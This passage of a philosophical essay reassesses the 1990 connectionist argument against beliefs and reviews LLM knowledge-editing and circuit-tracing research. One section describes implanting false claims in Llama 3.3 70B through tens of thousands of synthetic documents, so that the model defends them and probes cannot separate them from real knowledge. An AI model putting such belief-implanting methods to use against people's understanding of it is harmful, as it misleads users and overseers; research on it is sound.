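| The closed hotel | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

These are the three possibilities that common sense allows: he used both facts, only the train fact, or only the hotel fact. The weights stay the same, and each stores part of both facts. The example is hand-built. Because it has only two facts, a modeller could still redescribe the weights so that each fact had its own number, which is all Ramsey needs for his 1994 reply. But the example does show how Clouseau could switch from one fact to the other. A network with feedback can supply the trace itself, without a designer putting it into the input.

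Networks of this type already existed when the debate began. Jeffrey Elman's simple recurrent networks saved the values of their hidden units in context units and fed them back in at the next step. Elman trained one to predict the next word in sentences with a 23-word vocabulary. It learned, for instance, that in a sentence beginning "Any man that chases dogs that chase cats", the main verb must agree with "man", not the nearer plurals.

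However, feedback doesn't clearly favour the defenders of belief. In his 1994 review, Stich reports Clark's observation that in Elman's network every occurrence of a word has a separate internal representation, because the context is part of it. If the same is true of propositions, a network with feedback might have no recurring state for the fact about the train. Ramsey and colleagues could then cite that network as a better example than their own.

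### Depth

Network A's single hidden layer was normal for its time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, networks of the 1980s and early 1990s typically had one or two hidden layers, while deep networks have from five to several hundred. For the same number of units, extra depth can increase a network's power exponentially, because each layer can combine the patterns the previous layer detected.

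A second step may matter more to this argument than extra power. Clouseau retrieves one fact and uses it to reach another, as when he uses what he remembers about the train to decide about the butler. Network A only judges the sentence it receives. It never uses one stored proposition to reach another, so it contains no inference in which one could be active while another stayed idle. The 1990 paper bases its account of what beliefs do on inference and action, but looks for beliefs that fit this account in a network that performs neither.

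A network with several layers could retrieve an item at one stage and use it at a later one, even if the extra layers also gave it more places to mix propositions together. An investigator could then intervene between retrieval and use, which is not possible in Network A.

### One rule for the whole task

Network A's task raises a more specific problem. The pattern in the input codes, described earlier, amounts to a single rule, which Ramsey and colleagues don't mention. Write $x_1$ to $x_{16}$ for the sixteen input digits. The third digit is 1 for fish and 0 for dogs and cats, and digits 9 to 16 are the code for the predicate. Now let

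$$S = 10\,x_3 + (x_9 + x_{10} + \dots + x_{16})$$

$S$ is the number of ones in the predicate code, plus 10 if the sentence is about fish. A sentence is true exactly when $S$ is between 3.5 and 13.5.

| Sentence | $S$ | Truth value |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs or cats have scales, fins or gills | 2 | false |
| Dogs or cats have fur, paws or legs | 4 | true |
| Dogs or cats have fleas | 6 | true |
| Fish have scales, fins or gills | 12 | true |
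| Fish have eggs | 13 | true |
| Fish have fur, paws or legs | 14 | false |
| Fish have fleas | 16 | false |

The rule fits all sixteen of Network A's training sentences and the seventeenth that Ramsey and colleagues added for Network B. They left five combinations of an animal and an original predicate out of training. The rule also gives the right answer for these, including the two they tested, "Cats have legs" (4) and "Cats have scales" (2).

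Two hidden units are enough to apply it. Both compute $S$, but one becomes active when $S$ is above 3.5 and the other when it is above 13.5. The output unit outputs "true" when only the first is active. The network still works with the usual squeezing function in place of sharp thresholds if the weights are large. Multiplying all the weights and biases by 10 gives an output above .99 for every true sentence and below .01 for every false one, well inside the limits that Ramsey and colleagues set. One hidden unit would not be enough, because the output could then only rise or fall steadily with a single weighted sum, which is no better than having no hidden unit.

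The way the properties are coded helps explain the rule. The codes for the things dogs and cats have contain at least four ones, and the codes for the things fish have contain at most three. The first hidden unit is therefore active if the animal is a fish, the property belongs to dogs and cats, or both. The second is active if both conditions hold. A sentence is true when exactly one of them holds, which logicians call exclusive "or".

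In this two-unit network, "Dogs have fur" has no causal footprint, meaning that it makes no difference of its own to the network's processing or outputs. If the modeller removes the sentence from the list, the same rule still fits the other fifteen, and a network that follows the rule still answers "true" to the removed sentence. It would also have answered "true" to "Fish have eggs" before anyone added that sentence. The trace of the whole list in the network is a rule with three numbers: 10, 3.5 and 13.5.

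A system need not be connectionist to lack a separate part for each sentence it judges correctly. A conventional computer program could perform Network A's task in a few lines by counting the ones, adding 10 for fish and comparing the total with two limits. It would answer every question correctly, but no line would be the record of "Dogs have fur". Symbolic models of memory can also do without a separate record for each proposition. Collins and Quillian's networks, for example, can store once that animals have skin and derive from this that canaries do. So when a network that performs Network A's task has no separate part for each sentence, the reason may be the task rather than the distributed encoding.

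Henry's knowledge that the car keys are in the refrigerator is different, because no rule about keys or refrigerators would let him work it out. He has to store it. Network A's training set contains no fact like this, although Ramsey and colleagues used this type of fact to explain what discreteness is.

Adding an exception shows what happens to such a fact. If the dogs in a village are hairless, "Dogs have fur" is false there and all the other answers stay the same. The two-unit network can learn this if its first hidden unit uses new numbers. The unit now receives 1 for dogs, 3 for cats and 10 for fish, plus 6 if the predicate switches on the pair of digits for scales and 4 each for the pairs for fins and gills. It becomes active when the total exceeds 10. "Dogs have fur" gives 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, so the unit stays off and the answer is "false". "Dogs have paws" gives 11, "Cats have fur" gives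 11, and "Cats have scales" gives 9, so their answers don't change, and neither do those for any other combination of the three animals and the seven original predicates.

The exception changes only one of the network's outputs, but it changes every number that the first hidden unit uses except the one for fish. Someone who compared only the weights of the two networks, as Ramsey and colleagues compared Networks A and B, would find differences almost everywhere and might conclude that no single fact distinguished them.

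A fairer test of the 1990 argument would use facts that no short rule predicts. One could keep the sixteen sentences and shuffle their truth values. There are 8,008 ways to choose which six sentences are false, and few are likely to follow a rule as simple as this one. The network might need more hidden units, but networks can learn such lists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that deep networks can memorise the answer for every item in a large data set even when experimenters assign the answers at random. If individual sentences still left no separate trace in a network trained this way, distributed storage would be a much more likely explanation.

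### Whether Network A found the rule

None of this shows how Network A works. It has 73 weights and biases, and the training sentences leave most of them free to vary. On those sentences, the input to each hidden unit depends on only six numbers, one for each animal and one for each of the three pairs of predicate digits. The four hidden units therefore need 24 numbers, and the output unit needs five more. Even these 29 are far more than the rule requires, so backpropagation might have found one of many other solutions, such as a close variant of the rule or one in which different hidden units handle different groups of sentences.

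In the published values, none of the four hidden units is fully on or fully off when the input is "Dogs have fur". This suggests that if the network follows the rule, it does so in a much softer form than the two-unit version.

A comparison with Network B's weights wouldn't settle the question, because two networks can have opposite weights into a hidden unit and still behave identically. With the standard squeezing function, a modeller can reverse the signs of a hidden unit's bias and all the weights into and out of it, then adjust the output bias to keep the network's behaviour the same.

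If Network A did learn the rule, the 1990 paper would have a different problem. Hidden units that respond to fish, or to the properties of dogs and cats, are fairly easy to interpret symbolically, so the network would fail the second of the three conditions and would no longer be an example of the class. If it learned something else, it may still be an example, but someone has to find out what it learned. The coding table makes that easy to investigate. Anyone can retrain the network many times from different starting weights and check whether the hidden patterns fall into the three groups that the rule predicts, one for the true sentences and two for the false ones.

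### What the conditional form protects

Ramsey and colleagues reply to such complaints that they built their "tiny toys" to illustrate the three conditions and never meant them to model any substantial part of human memory. They answer only one of the specific charges against the networks, the one about generalisation. They say only that connectionists have at least something to say about scaling and about the charge that people can learn one fact at a time while a network needs massive retraining. Their main defence is that their thesis is conditional, so they "win by default" if models of this kind are wrong about human memory.

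Calling the thesis conditional answers a critic who says only that Network A is a bad model of memory. But it achieves little, because a conditional with a false "if" part is true whatever follows the "then". "If human memory is a card index, there are no beliefs" is true in the same sense. Ramsey and colleagues wanted to make a more interesting claim, that these models would give people a reason to stop believing that beliefs exist if the models succeeded. That claim requires a real connection between the two halves of the conditional, and calling the thesis conditional doesn't establish one.

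They could say that their case for connectionism ruling out belief doesn't depend on Network A. Their general argument is that distributed encoding leaves a network without discrete parts, and therefore without separate causes, and Network A only illustrates this. Similarly, a geometry teacher can prove something about every triangle while pointing to one on the board, and the proof fails only if it relies on a feature that other triangles lack, such as a right angle.

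Network A has several features that other networks in its class may lack. Its task follows one rule, its four hidden units are too few for ten separate entries, it keeps no trace of earlier inputs, and it draws no inferences. Any of these could explain why no stored sentence seems to act separately, and a reader who finds the network convincing can't tell which of them is responsible. So stating the conclusion as a conditional doesn't justify generalizing from Network A to its class. That generalization depends entirely on the general argument, whose weak point is the claim that items stored in the same weights can't have separate effects. The associative memories in the previous section are counterexamples to the strictest version of that claim.

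The charge about learning one fact at a time also puts the two halves of the conditional in tension. People can tell Henry where the keys are, and he remembers it without relearning everything else. A network that modelled his memory well would likewise let a modeller add one proposition and leave the others nearly unchanged, which is a large part of what Ramsey and colleagues mean by functional discreteness. As such networks become better models of human memory, they will therefore resemble Network A less in this respect. Ramsey and colleagues could still insist, correctly, that being able to add a fact separately doesn't make it a separate cause. But they could no longer use Henry's case and would have to rely on cases like Alice's and Clouseau's.

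### Belief-like features in the small networks

A critic can also accept the small networks as fair examples but deny that they lack beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Barbara Von Eckardt challenged in 2005 the claim that even these feedforward networks necessarily lack features corresponding to beliefs and desires. If she is right, the 1990 argument fails for Network A itself, whether or not larger networks are similar.

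The list network with ten hidden units shows that a feedforward network can contain a discrete state for each truth, so the general design doesn't rule out beliefs. The harder question is whether a network can have such states when its storage is distributed, as Ramsey and colleagues say it is in Network A.

Nicholas Shea proposed in 2007 that what a distributed network represents depends on how its hidden patterns cluster. On his view, the content belongs to the regions into which the patterns fall, not to particular units or single patterns. The encyclopedia lists two advantages that bear on the 1990 argument: these regions can be compared between networks of different designs, and they are causally involved in processing.

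Work by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell supports the first of these. They devised a way to measure how similar the hidden patterns are in networks with different structures, and found that networks trained on the same task developed strongly similar patterns. Ramsey and colleagues had said that the networks that store "Dogs have fur" form a chaotic collection with nothing lawlike in common. They may have thought so because they compared weights, which can differ greatly even when the hidden patterns are organised in much the same way.

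But clusters may be too coarse to count as beliefs. In the two-unit network that follows the rule, the ten true sentences all produce the same hidden pattern, with the first unit on and the second off. The cluster represents something like "this is true", or perhaps "this property suits this animal", and it doesn't distinguish "Dogs have fur" from "Fish have gills". Network A's patterns are more finely graded, with a separate point for each sentence. Even so, the 1990 objection was that a pattern lasts only while the network is processing a sentence. That objection applies to regions of patterns too, unless one identifies the belief with the network's lasting tendency to enter the region. Von Eckardt's conclusion is plausible for general beliefs, such as that fish lack what dogs and cats have. It is much harder to defend for the individual sentences on the list, because a network that follows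 a rule may not have stored them individually.

### Hand-built and trained examples

The objection that Network A is too small to count as evidence against beliefs applies equally to using Forster and Saidel's network as evidence for them. Egan calls their network "very simple", and one very simple network can't show that large connectionist systems generally store propositions separably.

Network A has to be typical, because Ramsey and colleagues use it to illustrate a whole class of models. *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* offers its network as a counterexample to the shared-activity principle, so that network need not be typical. A single exception refutes the principle, however small or artificial it is, but does not show how common such networks are.

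Suppose a modeller sets the weights of such a network by hand, to values that no training procedure would ever reach. The example would still prove that shared storage and separate effects are compatible, so nobody could deduce the absence of beliefs from distribution alone. But it would give no reason to think that any trained network has separable beliefs. Similarly, the two-unit network proves that a network can perform Network A's task without a list, but leaves open whether Network A does so.

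If training wouldn't produce a network, how much that matters depends on what the network is for. Stich distinguishes two ways to interpret a connectionist model. On what he calls the modest interpretation, only the finished network is supposed to resemble the human mind, and training is "a technological convenience" for setting the weights. On the developmentally realistic interpretation, the training process is also supposed to resemble the way people learn. So if a network does a task in something like the way people do, a defender of the modest interpretation can't dismiss it merely because somebody set its weights by hand.

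On the developmentally realistic interpretation, a network's origin matters, but backpropagation is the wrong standard. Stich points out that it is psychologically unrealistic and neurologically implausible, and that Clark concedes this in a footnote. If backpropagation never produced separable storage, we could conclude only that one engineering method doesn't produce it, and brains presumably learn in some other way. This also weakens the evidence from Network A, whose distributed encoding also came from backpropagation.

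The three 1990 conditions don't mention training, so a hand-built network can belong to the class. But Ramsey and colleagues explain the second condition by appealing to what learning algorithms do. They say that when an algorithm sets the weights, often no single unit or small group of units ends up representing a specific feature. Neither side in the 1990s debate counted how often this happens. To do so, a modeller would have to train many networks on facts that no rule predicts, vary their size and starting weights, then remove or change one fact at a time and record what happened to the others.

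## Changing one stored fact in a large language model

Language model researchers have carried out part of this experiment. In model editing, they adjust a trained model's weights to change one stored fact and leave the rest as they were. Such edits can test whether the facts in a language model can come and go separately, as Henry's belief about the car keys does. As with Forster and Saidel's network, success wouldn't settle cases like Clouseau's, which concern whether a fact was used in reaching a particular answer.

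### Facts that no rule predicts

Language models are a fairer test than Network A because much of what they learn follows no rule. Suppose a model has to give the birthplaces of 1,000 people, each from one of 64 towns, and nothing else about a person indicates the town. There are $64^{1000}$ possible lists of answers. Two models with the same design and weights have the same most probable answers, so models that store different lists must have different weights. Picking one town out of 64 takes 6 bits (yes-or-no choices), so the weights have to hold at least 6,000 bits about these people, and 6 more for each person added. Real birthplaces are partly predictable, since someone with a Danish name is more likely to come from Aarhus than from Lima, but this only reduces the number of bits needed for each fact. By contrast, a rule with three numbers covers all of Network A's sentences, and adding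 "Fish have eggs" to the list requires no extra storage.

A network must therefore store arbitrary facts item by item, in the sense that a different birthplace for one person requires a difference somewhere in the weights. Several facts can share the same weights, as in the associative memory, where each of the five facts had altered all four. But each arbitrary fact must have some effect of its own on the weights, which a single sentence in a rule-following network may not have. An experimenter can try to change that effect without changing the effects of other facts.

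### Tests on recent models

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) made the broadest recent comparison of editing methods in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*. They edited several models with publicly available weights, let each one write its answers freely, and had another model judge the answers. The table gives results, as percentages, for an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama to reason before answering. ROME and the newer AlphaEdit change the weights directly. SCR leaves the weights unchanged, looks up the new fact in a collection of texts and adds it to the prompt.

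| Method | Gives the new answer | Also when rephrased | Unrelated facts | Implied facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3 | 3 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME, one edit | 36 | 42 | 3 | 18.0 |
| AlphaEdit, one edit | 43 | 24 | 13.5 | 8.9 |
| ROME, many edits in a row | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit, many edits in a row | 46 | 35 | 8 | 7.6 |
| SCR, many facts in a row | 90 | 90 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

The unedited model scored only 15.5 on the unrelated questions, so it should score about the same after a harmless edit. After a single AlphaEdit edit, it scored close to that but gave the new answer less than half the time. A single ROME edit cut the score on those questions by four-fifths. AlphaEdit did better on the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B. Its results held fairly steady through a long series of edits, and the model gave the new answer 69 per cent of the time, while ROME and most other methods that change weights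 fell to nearly zero on every measure.

Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, found damage that the usual checks miss. After 1,000 edits, three of the five combinations of model and editing method did no better than guessing on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5 7B was one of them. Yet the edited facts came out right every time, and the standard check on neighbouring facts looked normal.

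Some editors preserved the exam score and still did harm. Anand showed the model passages that contradicted facts nobody had edited. The model had to choose between its own answer and the passage's, and Anand measured how well its confidence matched its accuracy. After 1,000 edits with a cautious form of fine-tuning (further training on the new facts), the exam score was exactly the same, but the measure of misplaced confidence had risen by 0.107, compared with 0.005 for random changes of the same size. When the model had to answer from retrieved documents, some of them false, its accuracy fell from 59 to 47 per cent. By the standard of Henry's case, this is a serious failure, because forgetting where the keys are shouldn't make him a worse judge of whom to believe. But these results came after 1,000 edits, and one edit may do very little of this kind of harm.

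Developers of newer methods report better results. *EvoEdit* (2025) reports that its method beat earlier ones on all five measures after 10,000 edits of Llama 3 8B. Those measures cover the new answer, rephrased prompts, unrelated facts and the quality of the generated text, but not implied facts or the use of evidence, so the method could do well and still cause the damage that Anand found.

Ren and colleagues offer an explanation for why damage accumulates. A model's activity varies a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. In layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, it varies over 100 million times as much along the most variable direction as along the least. An edit that shifts the activity by a small amount $c$ along a direction where it normally varies by $s$ causes a relative change of

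$$R = \frac{|c|}{s}$$

This is very large where $s$ is tiny, and later layers may depend on those directions. Over a series of ROME edits, larger values of $R$ went with lower scores on unrelated facts (a rank correlation of −0.91), but for AlphaEdit the correlation was close to zero. Both the distortion and the damage tend to grow with the number of edits, so they would be correlated even if neither caused the other. Ren and colleagues present the account as a hypothesis that further tests could refute.

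In the most demanding test of single facts, *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F rather than 350 °F. The researchers then gave the model tasks in which the claim mattered only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Models edited with AlphaEdit seldom applied the false claim in these tasks and abandoned it when challenged.

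Slocum and colleagues got much better results by training the model on 40,000 generated documents, including news articles and textbook passages, that described a world in which the claim was true. The model then used the false baking temperature in its work and defended it through four rounds of argument with another model. The method was less reliable for claims that contradict basic science. A model trained this way on an inverse cube law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

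These successes are stronger evidence about storage than the failures. If someone changes one fact and everything else stays the same, the model's facts are separable to that extent. If the attempt disrupts anything else, the facts may be entangled, or the editing method may be too crude.

### The method behind the editors

ROME, short for rank-one model editing, is the ancestor of MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed it to find out how a transformer stores facts. A transformer is the type of network behind current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the token's state. Every layer adds two things to the state:

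$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is the state after layer $l$. The term $a^{(l)}$ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The term $m^{(l)}$ comes from a feedforward network that works on one token at a time. This network has a single hidden layer, like Network A, but with thousands of hidden units. The model predicts the next token from the final token's state after the last layer.

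Meng and colleagues first looked for the internal states that GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, relies on to recall a fact. They gave it a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle", and recorded every state. Then they ran the prompt again with random noise added to the tokens for "Space Needle", which usually destroyed the answer. Finally, they repeated the noisy run but restored one recorded state, at a single token and layer, and let the computation continue from there. The more the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the more the recall depends on that state.

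They did this for 1,000 facts, at every token and layer. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 of those points. At that token, the feedforward networks of the middle layers had a much larger effect than attention (up to 6.6 points against 1.6). Meng and colleagues concluded that these networks retrieve stored information about a subject once the model has processed the name.

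To test this, they treated the outgoing weight matrix of one such feedforward network as an associative memory, where the key comes from a subject's name and the value contains the model's stored information about that subject. Suppose the edit changes Pierre Curie's area of work from physics to medicine.

1. They place Curie's name after various short random texts and average the activity that reaches the matrix at the last token of the name. This average is the key, $k_*$.
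2. They search for an output at the same point, $v_*$, that makes the model predict "medicine" but hardly changes how it continues "Pierre Curie is a".
3. They change the matrix so that the key retrieves the new value.

The last step uses a formula:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

$W$ is the old matrix, and $C$ summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia. The added matrix has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. For any other key $k$, the output changes by

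$$(v_* - Wk_*)\;\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The fraction is 1 for Curie's own key and 0 for a key that doesn't overlap with his after $C^{-1}$ has down-weighted the directions that many keys share. Crosstalk from an edit therefore follows nearly the same rule as in the small associative memories. AlphaEdit goes further and confines each change to directions that the model's existing keys hardly use.

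Meng and colleagues tried inserting 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. They counted an edit as successful if the model then assigned the new answer a higher probability than the true one. They also tested rephrased prompts and neighbouring subjects, which for Curie would be other physicists. The old answer is true of these neighbours, so it should remain more probable.

| Method | New answer wins | Also when rephrased | Neighbours keep the old answer |
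|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

At the time, this was the best combination of reach and precision reported on the test, and it looks much like changing one belief. The scores are lenient, however, because they depend only on the probabilities of two answers and not on anything else the model might write. This is partly why ROME does so much worse when Ren and colleagues let models answer freely. In one sample, the edited GPT-2 XL also wrote that Curie invented the first vaccine, which doesn't follow from his having worked in medicine.

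ROME changes one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) described in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts thousands of facts together and spreads the change over several layers. After they inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, the model gave the right answer for 96.7 per cent of them and for 89.7 per cent of the rephrased questions. Accuracy on unrelated facts fell only slightly, from 27.0 to 26.6 per cent, but it fell to 0.9 per cent when they made the same changes one after another with ROME.

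MEMIT's advantage came partly from making all the changes at once, which lets its formula balance the new keys against one another and against the old ones. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that 2,000 MEMIT edits made one by one steadily damaged neighbouring facts in GPT-J, though the model forgot only about a third as many earlier edits as it did with ROME. People learn facts one by one, so their learning is closer to this harder case.

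### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Tracing located facts in the middle layers, and ROME's edits worked best there, so the two results seemed to support each other. But Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. If tracing finds where a model stores a particular fact, editing that fact should work best in the layer where its trace is strongest.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this with 652 facts stored in GPT-J. They traced each fact, edited it in various layers, and measured how well the trace predicted the edit's success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the strength of the fact's trace in that layer raised this to 94.8 per cent. Many facts had their strongest traces outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually change, yet ROME succeeded on average more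 than 96 per cent of the time in every layer they tried except the last.

Hase and colleagues also tried other kinds of edit, including one that only lowers the probability of the right answer. Across all these edits and four editing methods, tracing never explained more than a further 3.2 per cent of the variation. This was true even when the edit only lowered the probability, which is closer to forgetting than replacement is, and where the fact's location might be expected to matter more. The experiments cover short English statements and two fairly small models, so larger models or other types of knowledge might behave differently.

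Hase and colleagues suggest that these results arise because an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. The layers all add to the same state, so a large addition at one point can outweigh smaller ones elsewhere. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They stress that tracing may still correctly show where the model carries information, which is a different question from which layer to edit.

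This removes one argument for discrete beliefs, which is that if changing certain weights changes the model's answer, the fact must be stored in those weights. It doesn't show that the fact has no specific location. An edit in one part of the model can override a fact stored in another, but that doesn't show whether the original fact is stored as a single item.

### Facts that should change together

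A good edit should sometimes change more than one fact. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) gives the example of changing the president of the United States from Biden to Trump, which should also change the first lady but not the capital or the currency.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built the standard test for the consequences of editing a fact. They counted only successful edits and only questions the model had answered correctly before the edit. The editing methods they tried averaged between 38 and 66 per cent across six kinds of question. Models nearly always gave the new answer when a question used another name for the subject, but they did much worse on logical consequences. GPT-2 XL, for example, got only 26.5 per cent of these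 right after a ROME edit.

This result counts against beliefs in language models on one part of propositional modularity: beliefs are supposed to cause other beliefs, and the edited fact doesn't. But it isn't evidence against functional discreteness. If a model names the new president and still names the old first lady, its facts are more separate than a person's. Such a model would fit the original story of Henry, who forgets one fact and nothing else, better than Egan's version, in which he also loses related beliefs. The same is true of a semantic network, unless its program worked out the consequences of the change.

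Some features of ROME do suggest excessive separation. Meng and colleagues point out that its edits work in only one direction. Editing "The Space Needle is in Seattle" doesn't change "Seattle's iconic landmark is the Space Needle", so an editor has to change both. A person who believed one of these would ordinarily believe the other.

However, excessive separation can't be the whole explanation. If it were, edited models would fail mostly by repeating their old answers. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures after ROME edits to an early Llama model and found the old answer in only 20.5 per cent. In 45 per cent the model wrote something like "unknown", and in the rest it gave a wrong answer or unrelated text. (The sample includes questions whose answers should have stayed the same, where repeating the old answer would not be a failure. The share for implied facts alone is therefore probably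 higher.)

Edits also damaged facts that should have stayed the same, such as who a musician's mother is after an edit to his sibling. After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the model answered only 37.6 per cent of such questions about the edited subject correctly, although it had answered all of them correctly before. Newer methods do better but haven't solved the problem. In a test of 100 single edits about well-known subjects in *SUIT* (2025), AlphaEdit preserved about 60 per cent of these facts and MEMIT 22 per cent. With all three editing methods in that test, the model failed every question that reached the edited fact through a different subject, such as who the siblings of a record label's founder are after an edit to the founder's siblings.

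The way these editors work probably explains both faults. The key comes from the subject's name, and all the model's information about the subject passes through the value that the key retrieves. Editing one property of Pierre Curie therefore puts his other properties at risk, because they are not separated enough from the edited one. A question that never mentions Curie produces a different key, so it may never retrieve the new value, even if its answer depends on the edited fact. In that case, the edit is too well separated from its consequences for other subjects. According to *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026), edits can also spread to seemingly unrelated facts that the model represents in similar ways, as one would expect from the rule about overlapping keys.

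Human beliefs also change in clusters, but the beliefs in a cluster depend on one another. Facts about Curie's mother and Curie's profession don't depend on each other, yet editing one in a model may damage the other merely because they share a name. So the finding that edits affect groups of facts doesn't show that a model's facts are like beliefs unless the facts in each group depend on one another.

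The models can often work out for themselves which facts should change together. Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and began the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. On the early Llama model, this beat ROME by 29 points on average. The model evidently had some ability to draw the consequences that editing its weights didn't use. Documents that describe a whole altered world may succeed for a related reason, which is that they state many of the consequences. Slocum and colleagues give each claim supporting background and implications partly to settle which other facts should change with it.

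### A new fact or a changed one

If an edit overrides other layers, the old fact may still be in the model. With ROME, it is still there in a simple sense, because the edited matrix is the old one plus a rank-one addition, and subtracting that addition restores the old model and its old answer.

The bookkeeping objection is weaker here than it was for the small associative memories, because the addition leaves detectable traces. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the addition's rank-one form can help identify which layer someone has edited. Facts that a model learned in training, through many small adjustments to all its layers, presumably leave no such trace. An edited fact may therefore be more discrete than those the model learned in training.

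An edit may also store something less than a fact. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used nine methods to edit Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. In one example, they changed the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The edited models completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but they also tended to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". Even when Liu and colleagues inserted the statement that her language is not English, the models then gave English as her language. All nine methods failed on negated questions in all four data sets, and did much worse when the model had to classify the new statement as true or false.

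The timing of the edit makes this failure less surprising. The model computes the key at the last token of "Darrieux", before it processes "is" or "is not", so the edited layer supplies the same value in both cases and only later processing can distinguish them. The same is true of facts learned in training, but the later layers have learned to use those values together with the rest of the sentence. An inserted value may only make one word more likely. If so, the edit has created an association between a name and a word, not a belief, because believing that her language is English rules out believing that it isn't. The test depends on how well unedited models complete negated sentences, because a model that already handles "not" badly will fail for reasons unrelated to the edit.

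These results limit what editing can contribute to the 1990 debate. A ROME edit adds an identifiable item to a matrix that already helps to store many others, and it changes nearly every number in that matrix. At best, the edit affects one answer and its paraphrases and little else. A large trained network can therefore hold items that share weights but have fairly separate effects. But someone calculated the item and inserted it, so, like any hand-built example, it does not show what training puts in such weights.

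To provide evidence about the facts that training produces, an edit would have to remove one of them rather than cover it up. Experiments that lower the probability of the right answer don't guarantee removal, because an override could have the same effect. Most editing studies don't attempt removal, since their purpose is to correct a model rather than erase a fact from it.

The facts that Slocum and colleagues implanted by training models on documents come closest to facts a model has learned in the ordinary way. They trained simple classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. The classifiers usually could not distinguish plausible false claims from genuine knowledge, but they could still distinguish claims that contradicted basic facts about the world. Each claim required tens of thousands of documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages,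 without which the model tended to bring up the implanted claim in answer to unrelated questions. Because each claim came with its background and consequences, the experiment added a small cluster of beliefs to the model, which is closer to what Egan's Henry loses than to the single belief that Ramsey and colleagues had in mind.

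## Finding which stored fact a large language model used

Editing can't show which stored fact a model used for a particular answer, because an edit changes what the model has stored. Clouseau has the same two facts throughout, and the question is which one he used.

Researchers can study which stored facts a language model uses by giving it prompts that take two steps to complete. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To complete this by reasoning, a model must first identify the singer as Stevie Wonder, whom the prompt doesn't name, and then use what it has stored about his mother. Yang and colleagues looked for both steps in the models' internal activity.

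*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have combined two stored facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, or taken a shortcut, such as repeating a completion memorised from a similar sentence in its training data.

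### Building an attribution graph

To find which stored fact a large language model used, Lindsey and colleagues drew an attribution graph, a diagram that shows which features are active on one prompt and how much each contributes to the others and to the answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to make one.

1. Researchers train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's feedforward networks. Its features are sparse, like those of a sparse autoencoder. Each feature reads a token's state at one layer and can add to the output of the feedforward networks at that layer and every later one. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
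2. They run the model on the prompt and record the active features. Whatever the features fail to reproduce goes into separate error terms. They also copy the model's attention patterns, which fix how much each token draws on each earlier one, and hold them constant.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one.
4. They remove the features and connections that matter least. This typically cuts the number of features and other items in the graph to a tenth and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour the graph explains.
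5. They label the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is its activity times the weight between them, and the total that reaches $t$ is the sum of all such contributions:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

Feature $t$ becomes active if $h_t$ is above its threshold. This is a way to measure contributions on a single occasion. The features stand in for the feedforward networks' hidden units, and the researchers hold the other sources of non-linearity fixed, so the totals are plain sums and the order of counting doesn't matter. The measurement is therefore exact for the replacement model, but it is evidence about Claude only if the two work the same way.

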